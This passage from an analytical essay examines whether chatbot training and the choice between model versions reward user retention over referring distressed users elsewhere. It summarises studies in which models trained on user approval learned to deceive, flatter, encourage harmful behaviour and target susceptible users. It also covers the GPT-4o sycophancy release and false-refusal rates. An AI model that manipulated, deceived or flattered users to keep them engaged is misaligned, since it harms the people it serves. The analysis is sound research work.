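Irvine and colleagues presented selection as a first step toward reinforcement learning, and planned to keep retraining both models on new conversations. Chai has since moved in that direction. A June 2025 press release (CHAI, 2025) lists best-of-N sampling, the selection method from the study, alongside DPO, SimPO, CPO and GRPO, which, unlike best-of-N, change the model's parameters. DPO (direct preference optimization), for example, raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The company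 credits these methods as a group with more engaging conversations and higher day-30 retention. It describes the training data as "real human preference signals", but doesn't specify whether those signals include continued conversation.

The release also reports that Chai's users spend 196% more time in the app than ChatGPT's users but have only 30% more sessions. Their average session is therefore about 2.3 times as long. Different people choose the two apps, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, but it does show that a large difference in time spent can come with a much smaller difference in number of visits.

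Other companies train on related signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has refined its social chatbots for engagement over 15 generations. OpenAI has used thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward.

### Thumbs-up as a proxy

Chai's results suggest that explicit approval, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating, is a weaker signal of engagement than behavior, such as sending another message. About 84% of star ratings on the app were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. A model that predicted ratings of three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%.

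Missing ratings could also put referrals at a disadvantage. Suppose 90% of the ratings for both replies are positive, but only 5% of users rate reply A, the referral, because many have left to make a phone call, while 10% rate reply B. If the company averages the ratings it receives, the replies tie at 0.90. If it counts thumbs-ups per reply sent, reply A gets 0.045 and reply B gets 0.090, so the referral scores half as high even though the users who rated it were just as likely to approve.

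In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what a chatbot learns when its only reward is user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Another language model simulated all the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the team trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and fewer like those in the bottom sixteenth. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

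In most runs, each starting situation produced only one conversation per round, so the ranking compared replies to different people. Almost any reply to an easily pleased user could rank in the top sixteenth. Unlike GRPO, this ranking doesn't cancel out the user's starting mood.

The table shows average ratings before and after training in each of the experiment's four environments. Every simulated user in these runs gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit.

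| Environment | Replies per conversation | Rating before and after | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | 4.3, 8.6 | To encourage drug use, theft and other things that tempted the user |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | 2.9, 8.3 | To claim that failed bookings had gone through, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | 2 | 8.4, 9.5 | To leave out the risks of a harmful choice, so that more users made it |
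| Political-questions | 1 | 6.8, 9.6 | To agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views |

So a horizon of one or two replies was enough for serious manipulation. The team also tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the model's behavior didn't get noticeably worse.

Not everyone in therapy-like conversations rewards harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The others gave higher ratings to replies that discouraged the harmful behavior. A short profile gave the model hints about which kind of user it was talking to. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the susceptible 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The susceptible users' average rating rose from 4.3 to 6.5, and the other users' rose from 6.8 to 7.1. In follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible, the model could identify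 them by a trait as arbitrary as preferring red to blue.

The same could happen with referrals. Suppose that for 98 of 100 distressed users, the chance of another message is 0.80 after either reply, so the referral leads by 0.04. For the other two, the chance drops to 0.50 after the referral, so at k = 0.2 reply B leads by 0.02. Averaged over all 100, the referral is still well ahead. But a model that can tell the two groups apart scores highest by referring the 98 and keeping the other two in conversation. A company that checked only the overall referral rate would see it fall by at most two percentage points.

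None of the four environments tested referrals. Social isolation was one of the 12 problems in therapy-talk, but the team measured whether the model encouraged the harmful behavior, not whether it sent anyone to a friend or a professional. The instructions for the simulated user in therapy-talk are more relevant, because they describe a user who hates replies that refuse to engage or feel scripted. Such a user could well give a stock referral to a hotline a low rating, but might not do so for a warm and specific one.

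One transcript does mention return visits. The researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered a man who was tempted to take methamphetamine to get through his shifts. In that reasoning, the model aimed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". Training in this environment rewarded the rating of a single reply, so the model could not have learned this aim from users returning. The prompt had also told the model to keep asking why it wanted each of its goals, and the researchers warn that such written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. The phrase may come from the model's role as a therapist in an app.

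Filtering the training data helped only partly. In one test, before each update, another model removed conversations it judged harmful. When helping with bookings, the chatbot stopped lying about failed ones, but it became more likely to steer people away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about a film festival with subtitles. Replies that leave out a referral would be even harder to filter. Reply B is kind and contains nothing false, so a judge looking for harmful statements would have no reason to remove it.

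### Credit for the whole conversation

*Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) shows how to treat a whole conversation as one episode using ordinary tools for single replies. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard algorithm for the last step of RLHF. The paper's main example is a system at Meta that suggests messages for a business to send to a customer. The reward is 1 if the customer agrees to buy something or shares contact details, and 0 otherwise.

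The method first collects conversations with the current chatbot. For each suggested message, it adds up the rewards that came later in the conversation, giving slightly less weight to more distant ones. It then trains a model, called a Q-function, to predict this total from the conversation so far and the suggested message. The Q-function replaces the usual reward model, and PPO trains the chatbot on one reply at a time. The method then collects new conversations with the improved chatbot and repeats the process. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy does at least as well as the old one on the Q-function in every situation, it also does at least as well over the whole conversation.

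Outsiders can't infer the training horizon from the structure of the training loop, because a loop with one prompt, one reply and one score can look exactly like the RLHF of 2022 even when the score predicts the next ten turns.

In the breakup example, a longer horizon makes the proxy much stronger. Suppose the reward counts every further user message in the conversation, and the chance of another message stays at 0.50 each time after reply A and 0.80 each time after reply B. The expected number of further messages is 0.50 / (1 − 0.50) = 1 after the referral and 0.80 / (1 − 0.80) = 4 after reply B. Without discounting,

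Reward for A = 0.70 + k

Reward for B = 0.66 + 4k

Reply B now leads once k exceeds about 0.013, a tenth of the earlier threshold. A longer horizon would help the referral just as much if the reward counted something that referrals improve, such as whether the user has a plan for the night by the end of the conversation.

Either way, the horizon ends with the conversation. Iterative PPO defines all rewards after that point as zero, so messages get no credit if the customer writes again a week later.

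The same limit applies to a method designed for people in distress. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models for emotional support with a simulated user. They represent the user's needs as a point in three dimensions, and its distance from the origin measures how much support the user still needs. After each reply, a judge model updates the point, and the reward is the reduction in distance. A reply also gets credit for later progress through the discounted sum of rewards introduced earlier, which here runs to the last turn. Suppose the distance starts at 10 and is 8, 9 and 3 after three replies. The immediate rewards are 2, −1 and 6. Without discounting, the totals from each reply onward are 7, 5 and 6. The second reply made the user feel worse, but its total is positive because the conversation ended well, as might happen after a difficult but useful question. MICA compares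 each total with those of other dialogues at the same turn, does something similar with the immediate rewards, and trains on a mixture of the two.

This method raised the open model Qwen3-32B's score on a benchmark of simulated support conversations from 68.9 to 84.2. GRPO, which gave each dialogue a single score, reached 73.6. However, the training environment was adapted from the same benchmark, and the gain was much smaller on a separate test of emotional intelligence, from 74.0 to 75.7.

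MICA's reward has no bonus for long conversations, and the judge could reward a good referral immediately. But if the call to the sister makes the user feel better, that relief comes after the last turn and receives no reward, while the comfort from reply B comes during the dialogue and counts in full. A reward based entirely on the user's well-being can therefore undervalue referrals, even if nobody at the company is trying to keep users.

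### Feedback after simulated consequences

Simulating that benefit is one way to count it without waiting for it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators judge a reply only after seeing what it would probably lead to. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator has to guess how useful advice will turn out to be, so a chatbot can earn a higher rating by making the prospects sound better than they are.

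In the main test, a simulated shop, the chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer has to ask about them. After the chat, the customer picks a product or leaves without buying. A larger language model simulates the customer and what happens next, then gives the feedback. Training still ends with a single interaction, and the reward is available immediately because the future is simulated.

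Liang and colleagues scored the customer's real benefit separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks a required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the customer needs an 8K television and none of the three has 8K, an honest answer leads to no sale and scores 0, while a false promise that leads to a sale scores −1. The model trained with immediate feedback learned to claim that some of the televisions had 8K, while the model trained with hindsight feedback said that none did.

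An experiment with 200 people gave similar results. Immediately after the chat, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement, the rating for the immediate-feedback chatbot fell to 2.65, while the rating for the hindsight chatbot was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for immediate feedback and 23% for hindsight.

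Telling someone that none of the products fits, like telling them that a chatbot isn't the right source of help, can be less satisfying in the moment but better afterwards. Suppose evaluators read a plausible account of the rest of the night before rating the two replies to the distressed user. In that account, she talks to her sister and gets some sleep after reply A, but is still typing at two in the morning after reply B. If the ratings changed from 0.70 and 0.66 to 0.80 and 0.60, training would turn against the referral only if the weight on the next message exceeded 0.67, instead of 0.13.

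That is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, whose outcomes were easier to simulate. Whether a television has 8K doesn't depend on how the chatbot describes it. Liang and colleagues rely on this independence when they argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated outcome, even if the simulation contains errors. But how a user's night goes after a breakup depends partly on what the chatbot wrote. The simulator would also have to know how often the user's sister picks up and how long the wait for a counselor is. If it always simulated a helpful sister, the chatbot would learn to refer users too often.

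The result also depends on which consequences the developer chooses to simulate. If the evaluator sees how the user slept, hindsight probably raises the referral's rating. If the simulation instead predicts how often the user will open the app next month, and the company rewards more visits, the same method would lower the referral's rating for reducing them.

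## The case that choosing between model versions rewards retention

Companies usually train several versions of a model and compare them before releasing one. Even if each gradient update uses data from only one conversation, the comparison can run for a week or more, long enough to show which version people return to. If the company releases that version, return visits have influenced the chatbot's behavior without being part of any reward. Choosing between finished models, or between recipes for training them, forms an outer loop around the gradient updates.

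Suppose a company trains two model versions on the same kind of ratings. Because of small differences in the training data, version X gives the distressed user reply A (the referral) 80% of the time, and version Y gives it 20% of the time. With ratings of 0.70 for the referral and 0.66 for reply B, X averages 0.692 on this prompt and Y averages 0.668. But the user has an average of 6.8 later sessions after X and 9.2 after Y. More gradient training on the ratings would move both versions toward the referral, but a company that released whichever version had more return visits would choose Y.

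Companies make such comparisons with A/B tests like Chai's, which randomly assign users to versions and record what they do.

### Copying the best learners

Agents trained with the plain policy gradient almost never learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma against their earlier selves. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once. After a set number of rounds, called the interval, it ranks the learners by their reward in the last round and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It then slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners still used the same short-sighted update, but they often learned to cooperate.

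The rewards in the game explain why. Cooperating costs half a point in the current round, whatever the agent did before, so the gradient always pushes toward defection. Selection compares learners with different habits. If a learner cooperates with probability p in every round, it also cooperated in the previous round with probability p, which adds a full point now. Its expected reward in the round used for ranking is therefore

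p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

This is 0 for a learner that always cooperates and −1/2 for one that always defects, so the cooperators tend to survive.

Cooperation was more common with short intervals, which allow more rounds of copying, and with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. It even appeared when the interval was a single round. That is surprising, because a cooperator that switches to defecting immediately gains half a point. Krueger and colleagues trace the start of an example with five agents that all cooperate until agent 1 switches. Applying the same copying rule for a few more rounds gives this table:

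| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Each of the others | Copying after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Agent 1 replaces agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Agent 2 replaces agent 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 1 |
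| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 2 |

Defection spreads for one round, then the defectors suffer from their own earlier choices and cooperators replace them. Krueger and colleagues think selection relies on the same correlation between successive choices that kept some Q-learning agents cooperating. When they instead used a policy gradient in the outer loop to raise the total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round.

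An A/B test that keeps users on one version works similarly. The people who open version Y on Friday are the ones who stayed after Y's replies on Monday, so Y benefits from having kept them, even if no update to Y accounted for Friday.

### A news recommender and a partial remedy

Krueger and colleagues also added selection to their simulated news site, where the mix of users drifted even under ordinary training. The site had ten types of users and ten types of articles, and its recommender was a small neural network.

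The team ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, giving every learner its own copy of the site. They ran the trials both with and without copying the most accurate learners every ten steps, using the same random seeds. With copying, predictions became accurate sooner, but the audience also changed faster and users' interests moved further from where they started. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. A recommender can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

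The additional drift appeared only at accuracies above 60%. Below that, learners in the copied populations shifted the audience less than the others did. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the opportunity that selection creates. The result also depended on building the site so that the audience started out evenly mixed and users' loyalty to the site changed faster than their interests.

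Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment after every step. If a learner cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer improves the first learner's rank. Swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% in the smallest population, which had ten learners, when copying happened after every round. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation in all runs.

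On the news site, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift under selection, and without selection it mostly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues had doubted that it would suit this environment, because the copies of the site develop different audiences and the best recommendation in one may be poor in another.

A chatbot company could try something similar by picking a version at random for every session. If reply B brings a user back, the next session is equally likely to go to version X or version Y, so counting sessions per version would no longer favor Y. But the company could still attribute each return to the version the user last talked to, which would restore the advantage. Also, someone who has spent months with a chatty version may respond differently to both X and Y than a newcomer would.

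### Meta's social chatbots

The March 2026 report on CharacterFlywheel is the most detailed public account of an outer loop in a commercial chatbot. In it, Nie and colleagues describe how Meta improved the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team, whose stated goal was engagement, went through 15 versions. It tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight on the public product, up to spring 2025.

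Each cycle began with conversations from the version in use. Trained annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, and the team trained a reward model to predict their choices. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on selected replies, made small corrections with preference training, and finished with reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model was trained only on the next reply in fixed, partly finished conversations. The main reward came from the annotators' preferences. The policy gradient argument implies that none of these updates could take a user's later visits into account.

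Nie and colleagues also trained smaller models to predict what users would do after a reply. They tried five signals: a further message within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only the predictors for a further message and a thumbs-up, and used them to help rank candidate replies for the fine-tuning data. The further-message predictor could work against referrals, because a user who talks to her sister on the phone for an hour before messaging the chatbot again would count as not having continued.

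The team found these predictors too easy to exploit when used directly as rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and goodnight wishes are common, so the predictors favored flattery. They also depended too much on how satisfied the user had been earlier in the conversation, rather than on the quality of the latest reply.

Return visits came into the process through the A/B tests. For each new version, Meta typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, and compared the groups over seven days. The team used two measures:

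Breadth = average share of periods in which a user engages

Depth = average total engagement among users who engage at all

The report's appendix gives daily participation and messages sent as examples of inputs to the metrics. If the periods are days, a user who comes only on Monday and Thursday contributes 2/7 to breadth, however long the chats last. Breadth therefore reflects both whether people use the product at all and how often they return within the week. The table shows the percentage change for each public version, with approximate 95% margins of error.

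| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38 (± 1.3) | +3.5 (± 4.4) |
| V9 | +1.73 (± 1.0) | +1.4 (± 4.5) |
| V10 | +2.09 (± 1.2) | +3.8 (± 3.5) |
| V11 | +4.47 (± 1.0) | +18.2 (± 2.5) |
| V12 | +0.05 (± 0.4) | −2.9 (± 2.7) |
| V13 | +2.12 (± 0.6) | +19.4 (± 2.3) |
| V14 | +8.8 (± 2.4) | +11.2 (± 3.9) |
| V15 | +0.41 (± 0.5) | +5.0 (± 1.0) |

Six of the eight versions improved on both measures. The report's summary describes seven as improvements, and each measure did rise in seven versions, but not the same seven. In four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14), the gains on both measures exceeded the margin of error. If the changes in breadth compounded from one version to the next, the total gain would be about 21%. Not all of that gain came from the replies themselves, since being able to ask for images accounted for about 1.7 points in V9, and images that the chatbot sent unprompted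 contributed to the gain in V10.

The inner and outer loops gave opposite results for V12. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored V12's reply above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version. On prompts from internal testers, the rate was only 43.7%, and in the A/B test users sent fewer messages. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had exploited errors in the reward model, and decided to keep later win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%. This limit isn't a reliable guide, though, because V14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth.

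Engagement during a week with real users showed that V12 was not the best model yet, although a company that trained only on predicted preferences would have had reason to think it was.

Meta also used the A/B tests to decide how to train later models, and such choices affect every version that follows. The team switched from another preference method to GRPO, an algorithm that compares several replies to one prompt, after a test showed that GRPO increased breadth by 1.5%. In another test, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's conversations produced 1.6% more breadth and 10.6% more depth than reinforcement learning on older prompts.

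Habits can also pass from one version to the next through the conversations used as prompts. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the earlier turns in its prompts. If a released version seldom referred anyone elsewhere, the next version might pick up that habit from that version's conversations.

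### Preachiness, refusals and referrals

Nie and colleagues didn't measure referrals, but they used a judge model to flag two related faults: a preachy tone, meaning moralizing or lecturing, and false refusals of acceptable requests. The share of replies without a preachy tone rose from 76.3% in V4 to 94.9% in V11. False refusals on real users' prompts fell from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15, according to the appendix, although the main text gives a fall from over 20% to under 5%.

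A judge could reasonably call a referral a false refusal if the chatbot only recommends a counselor and won't discuss the breakup, and might call it preachy if the chatbot adds a paragraph on the importance of professional help. Reply A is kind and specific, so it might pass both checks. Selecting against these faults could therefore remove stock referrals and leave the good ones, which might be better for users.

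Choosing between model versions could also make all referrals rarer. Annotators check every batch for false refusals, but the metrics don't track failures to refer someone who needed help. The fine-tuning data did include safety examples, and new versions had to pass automated safety checks and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. Those checks would probably protect crisis referrals better than everyday ones, such as a suggestion to call a sister after a breakup.

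### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, its process for choosing between model versions favored one for which the company soon apologized. OpenAI later wrote that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but according to OpenAI, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

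Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests and an A/B test with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail about that decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions with slightly different recipes, and OpenAI selected a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come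 back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected. One member said HH seemed off, too eager to continue the conversation and to validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

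The previous version, GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. OpenAI kept GG because returning to an earlier version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Developers choose between whole models, so they can keep a fault if it comes with enough improvements.

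This is good evidence that a company can release a version that more users return to daily despite an objection to its behavior, but weaker evidence that the return rate decided the release. OpenAI's account lists ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" as the measures in its A/B tests, without mentioning return visits, and HH also did well on preferences. The flattery came from training, and the process of choosing between versions did not stop it. Neither account reports how often HH or GG referred people to others.

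OpenAI said in an August 2025 statement that it watches return visits, and a spokesperson confirmed this to the reporters. In the same statement, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment. Such a measure could score a referral well if it led to a better week for the user, or it could be based largely on return visits.

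Commercial pressure continued in October 2025, when, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* later reported record numbers of daily and weekly users. A company can meet a target for the whole product through advertising or new features, so the target doesn't show that OpenAI selects models by their return rates.

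After the rollback, OpenAI also promised to block launches over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good. This could stop another version like HH, but it would protect referrals only if the company tests for them or its testers notice they are missing.

### How much of this pressure reaches referrals

HH's flattery could affect almost any conversation, but most conversations give no reason for a referral. Suppose that 1% of conversations do, that versions X and Y refer in 80% and 20% of them, and that each referral costs four later sessions, as in the breakup example. The difference per conversation is

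0.01 × (0.80 − 0.20) × 4 = 0.024 sessions

If the average conversation leads to 10 later sessions, this is a difference of 0.24%. The result depends heavily on what people use the chatbot for and on how far apart the versions are:

| Conversations that call for a referral | Referral rates of the two versions | Difference in later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% and 50% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 80% and 20% | 0.24% |
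| 10% | 55% and 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 80% and 20% | 2.4% |

The last row might describe a companion app that many people use for emotional support. For a general assistant, a gap of 60 percentage points between two candidates would already be extreme.

Meta's most precise test had a margin of error of about 0.44 points on breadth, so it would usually have missed a difference of 0.24%. Detecting a difference that small 80% of the time would take about seven times as many users. A service like ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, could run a test of that size.

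Other differences between the versions matter more than the precision of the test. The changes in breadth across Meta's eight versions had a standard deviation of about 3 points. Suppose that factors other than referrals make X and Y differ by a normally distributed random amount with that standard deviation. Version Y, which refers less, would then win about 53% of the time. Over eight choices, the version with fewer referrals would win 4.3 times on average, compared with 4 if referrals had no effect on return visits.

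The pressure is much stronger when a version that refers users elsewhere less often also has a trait that affects every conversation. Suppose Y is also warmer and more eager to keep talking, and this raises return visits by 2% overall. Y would then win about 77% of the time, and about 75% of the time even if referrals had no effect on return visits. The company would be selecting for warmth and getting the lower referral rate with it. HH had roughly this combination of eagerness and validation, although nobody has reported whether it referred people less.

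Selection for retention could increase referrals through other traits. A version that understands people's problems better may keep more users and also notice sooner when someone needs a doctor. And if good referrals make users trust the chatbot and return more often, the 0.24% changes sign and selection favors version X.

The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that A/B testing had probably not done much to shape chatbots by late 2025, because each test provides so little information. A decision to release or reject an update provides at most one bit, and choosing the best of eight candidates provides three. Reinforcement learning can use a separate score for each of tens of thousands of replies. The post predicts that A/B testing will have more influence as companies test more changes, and counts five announced updates to ChatGPT in October 2025. OpenAI had bought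 Statsig, a company that makes A/B testing software, the month before.

The post lists behaviors that such testing might encourage, including flattery, unnecessary follow-up questions and a reluctance to say "I don't know", since that answer might send the user to another model. It also suggests that a chatbot might recommend a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature for free. Recommending a competitor would send the user away, as a referral does, though it isn't a referral in the sense used here. The post speculates that learning one such habit could encourage others.

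In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith likewise expects outer loops to be weaker than gradient descent in many cases. He imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft and learn as they go. The developer then keeps the agent that does best in the final game. This selection creates some pressure to sacrifice early games for the last one, but perhaps much less pressure than the updates within each game create. He also considers "grad student descent", in which researchers try many training methods and keep those that work best. He thinks this kind of selection is generally weak enough to ignore when estimating the chance that models will fake good behavior to gain power.

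The experiments by Krueger and colleagues partly support this view. Selection overcame the gradient when populations were large and copying was frequent, whereas Meta publicly tested eight versions in about eight months. But product testing can select for retention more directly, because a company can rank its models by return visits, while population-based training ranked learners by the reward in a single round.

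Carlsmith's conclusion also concerns a much more elaborate behavior than leaving out a suggestion to call someone. He uses "slack" to mean how far training lets behavior fall short of the highest possible reward. When slack is high, a weak outer loop has more influence because the gradient does little to counteract it. If the two replies were rated 0.70 and 0.66, further training would slowly undo the choice of version Y. If raters were indifferent between them, further training would leave Y's low referral rate in place.

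## What memory across sessions changes

In all the examples so far, the chatbot has had no record of earlier conversations with the distressed user. Many chatbots now keep notes on a user, or search earlier conversations, and put what they find in the prompt when the user returns. A model with such a memory might read that it suggested calling a sister on Monday and that the user then stayed away for ten days. Memory makes information from the first session available in the second, but training can penalize the referral for lost visits only if data from the later sessions is used in the update for the first reply.

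### Carrying information and carrying credit

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a task's memory length separately from its credit assignment length. Memory length is how far back an agent has to look to choose well now. Credit assignment length is how many steps of reward, starting with the current step, one has to add up before the best action has a higher total than the others.

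Suppose each later session is worth 0.02, and the user comes back once a week, exactly 6 times after reply A (the referral) and 10 times after reply B. The visits are equal for the first six weeks, so the referral keeps its lead of 0.04. Reply B catches up in week eight and leads from week nine. The credit assignment length is therefore ten sessions, counting the first, even though the model can choose between the replies without remembering earlier sessions.

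Ni and colleagues tested the two abilities with a pair of mazes. In both, an agent walks down a long corridor and must turn toward one of two goals at the end, and a sign near the start shows which. In the passive maze, the agent starts at the sign and only has to remember it. In the active maze, the sign is one step behind the starting point, and the agent gets no reward for going back to read it until the end of the corridor. Agents built on a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, solved the passive maze even when it took 1,500 steps but failed the active maze at 250. These networks were tiny, so the step counts don't carry over to current models, but an agent can evidently have more than enough memory for a task and still not learn which early action led to the reward.

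### Three ways to add memory

The simplest option is to train the model on single replies, as in ordinary RLHF, and add memory only at deployment, by inserting notes into its prompts. The model isn't updated afterward, so training can't penalize a referral for lost visits. The notes can still change how often the model refers a user elsewhere. If a note records that a user thought it was cold of the model to suggest calling her sister, a model trained to respect preferences will probably be less willing to suggest it next time. It would be responding to her complaint, whether or not she had stayed away. And if a model already had a goal of keeping its users, perhaps one that had generalized too far in the way Carlsmith describes, notes would help it pursue that goal.

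A company can also include notes in the training prompts but reward each session separately. The prompt for the second session then contains a note about the first, and the model learns to use it. The replies that the algorithm compares for that prompt all share the same note and returning user, so whatever the first reply contributed cancels out. The first reply therefore gets the same update as it would without memory, which is 0.01 toward the referral if the model starts out choosing each reply half the time. In the formula that Jiang and colleagues used for repeated attempts at a puzzle, this setup corresponds to a discount factor of zero between attempts, with the record of earlier attempts still in the prompt.

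Memory can make a learner more short-sighted. In the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used, some Q-learning agents kept cooperating because they couldn't see their previous choice, so they averaged together the rewards from rounds after they had cooperated and rounds after they had defected. If such an agent could remember its previous choice and kept separate averages, it would learn to defect, because defecting earns half a point more than cooperating whether it had previously cooperated (1/2 versus 0) or defected (−1/2 versus −1).

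If the company adds up reward over sessions, training can penalize the referral for lost visits, and nobody has to intend this. Suppose the company simply sums the ratings from all of a user's sessions, and later sessions average 0.70:

Total for A = 0.70 + 6 × 0.70 = 4.90

Total for B = 0.66 + 10 × 0.70 = 7.66

The update is now 0.25 × (4.90 − 7.66) = −0.69, which pushes the chatbot strongly away from the referral. If the company uses the average rating instead, A scores 0.700 and B scores 0.696, so the referral stays slightly ahead.

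The penalty comes from the sum, so a model that forgot everything between sessions would receive it too. Memory lets the model respond to it selectively. Suppose half of all users come back 10 times after either reply, while the other half come back 10 times after reply B but only twice after a referral. The averages are still 10 and 6. If each later session is worth 0.006, a model that can't tell the groups apart gets 0.736 for the referral and 0.720 for reply B, so it learns to refer everyone. If the model's notes show which group a user is in, it learns to refer only the first half. For the other half, it gets 0.720 for reply B and 0.712 for the referral, so it learns to keep them talking. Williams and colleagues saw similar targeting when a short profile included hints about which users would reward harmful advice.

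### What one user's memory leaves out

A model might also infer from its notes, without any training update, that referrals tend to reduce visits. But the model reads a single user's notes when that user starts a new session, so the notes cover only sessions after which the user came back. The model can see that a user stayed away for three weeks, but not that a user left for good.

How much this hides depends on how the losses are distributed. In the running example, the referral reduces the number of later sessions by four per user on average. That could happen because 40 of every 100 users leave for good after it, while the other 60 come back 10 times each, as they would have after reply B. The model then rereads only the memories about those 60 users. Each contains a referral followed by the usual visits, so the reasonable inference would be that referrals don't reduce visits. If all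 100 users came back somewhat less often instead, each memory would contain longer gaps, and the loss would at least be visible.

A visible gap between sessions is still hard to interpret, because the user may have felt better, been busy or switched to another chatbot. One person's history also usually contains too few referrals for a comparison. The company's database includes people who left, so a model that could read many users' histories would not be limited to data from users who returned. Neither would a model that the company runs while the user is away, for instance to write a reminder.

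Shops have a related problem, because their sales records leave out customers who found the shelf empty. Bansal and colleagues corrected for this in their wholesale model. If a product sold 9,000 grams on a day when it was out of stock for 8 of 16 opening hours, demand was probably about 18,000 grams. This works because the business records how long the shelf was empty, but a chatbot's notes on a user contain no comparable figure for visits that never took place.

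### Training a model to take better notes

Several methods train the memory itself. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) simulated users who each bring a chatbot 20 problems from a field such as mathematics or medicine, one per session. Each user has three preferences for how the chatbot behaves, such as short answers with the key points at the end. When a reply violates a preference, the user complains and makes no progress on the problem. After each session, the chatbot writes a reflection on what it has learned about the user and updates its memory, which it sees in the next session.

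The team trained two small models to write these reflections. A judge model scored how completely each reflection covered the preferences in the user's complaints. The reward was this score plus a bonus for correct format. It didn't depend on how later sessions went, so the team could calculate it as soon as a session ended. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged over all sessions and subjects.

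| Version | Problems solved | Complaints per session | Conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 36.2% | 2.67 | 14.8 |
| Memory, no training | 35.2% | 2.62 | 14.7 |
| Memory, trained reflections | 39.6% | 2.01 | 14.0 |

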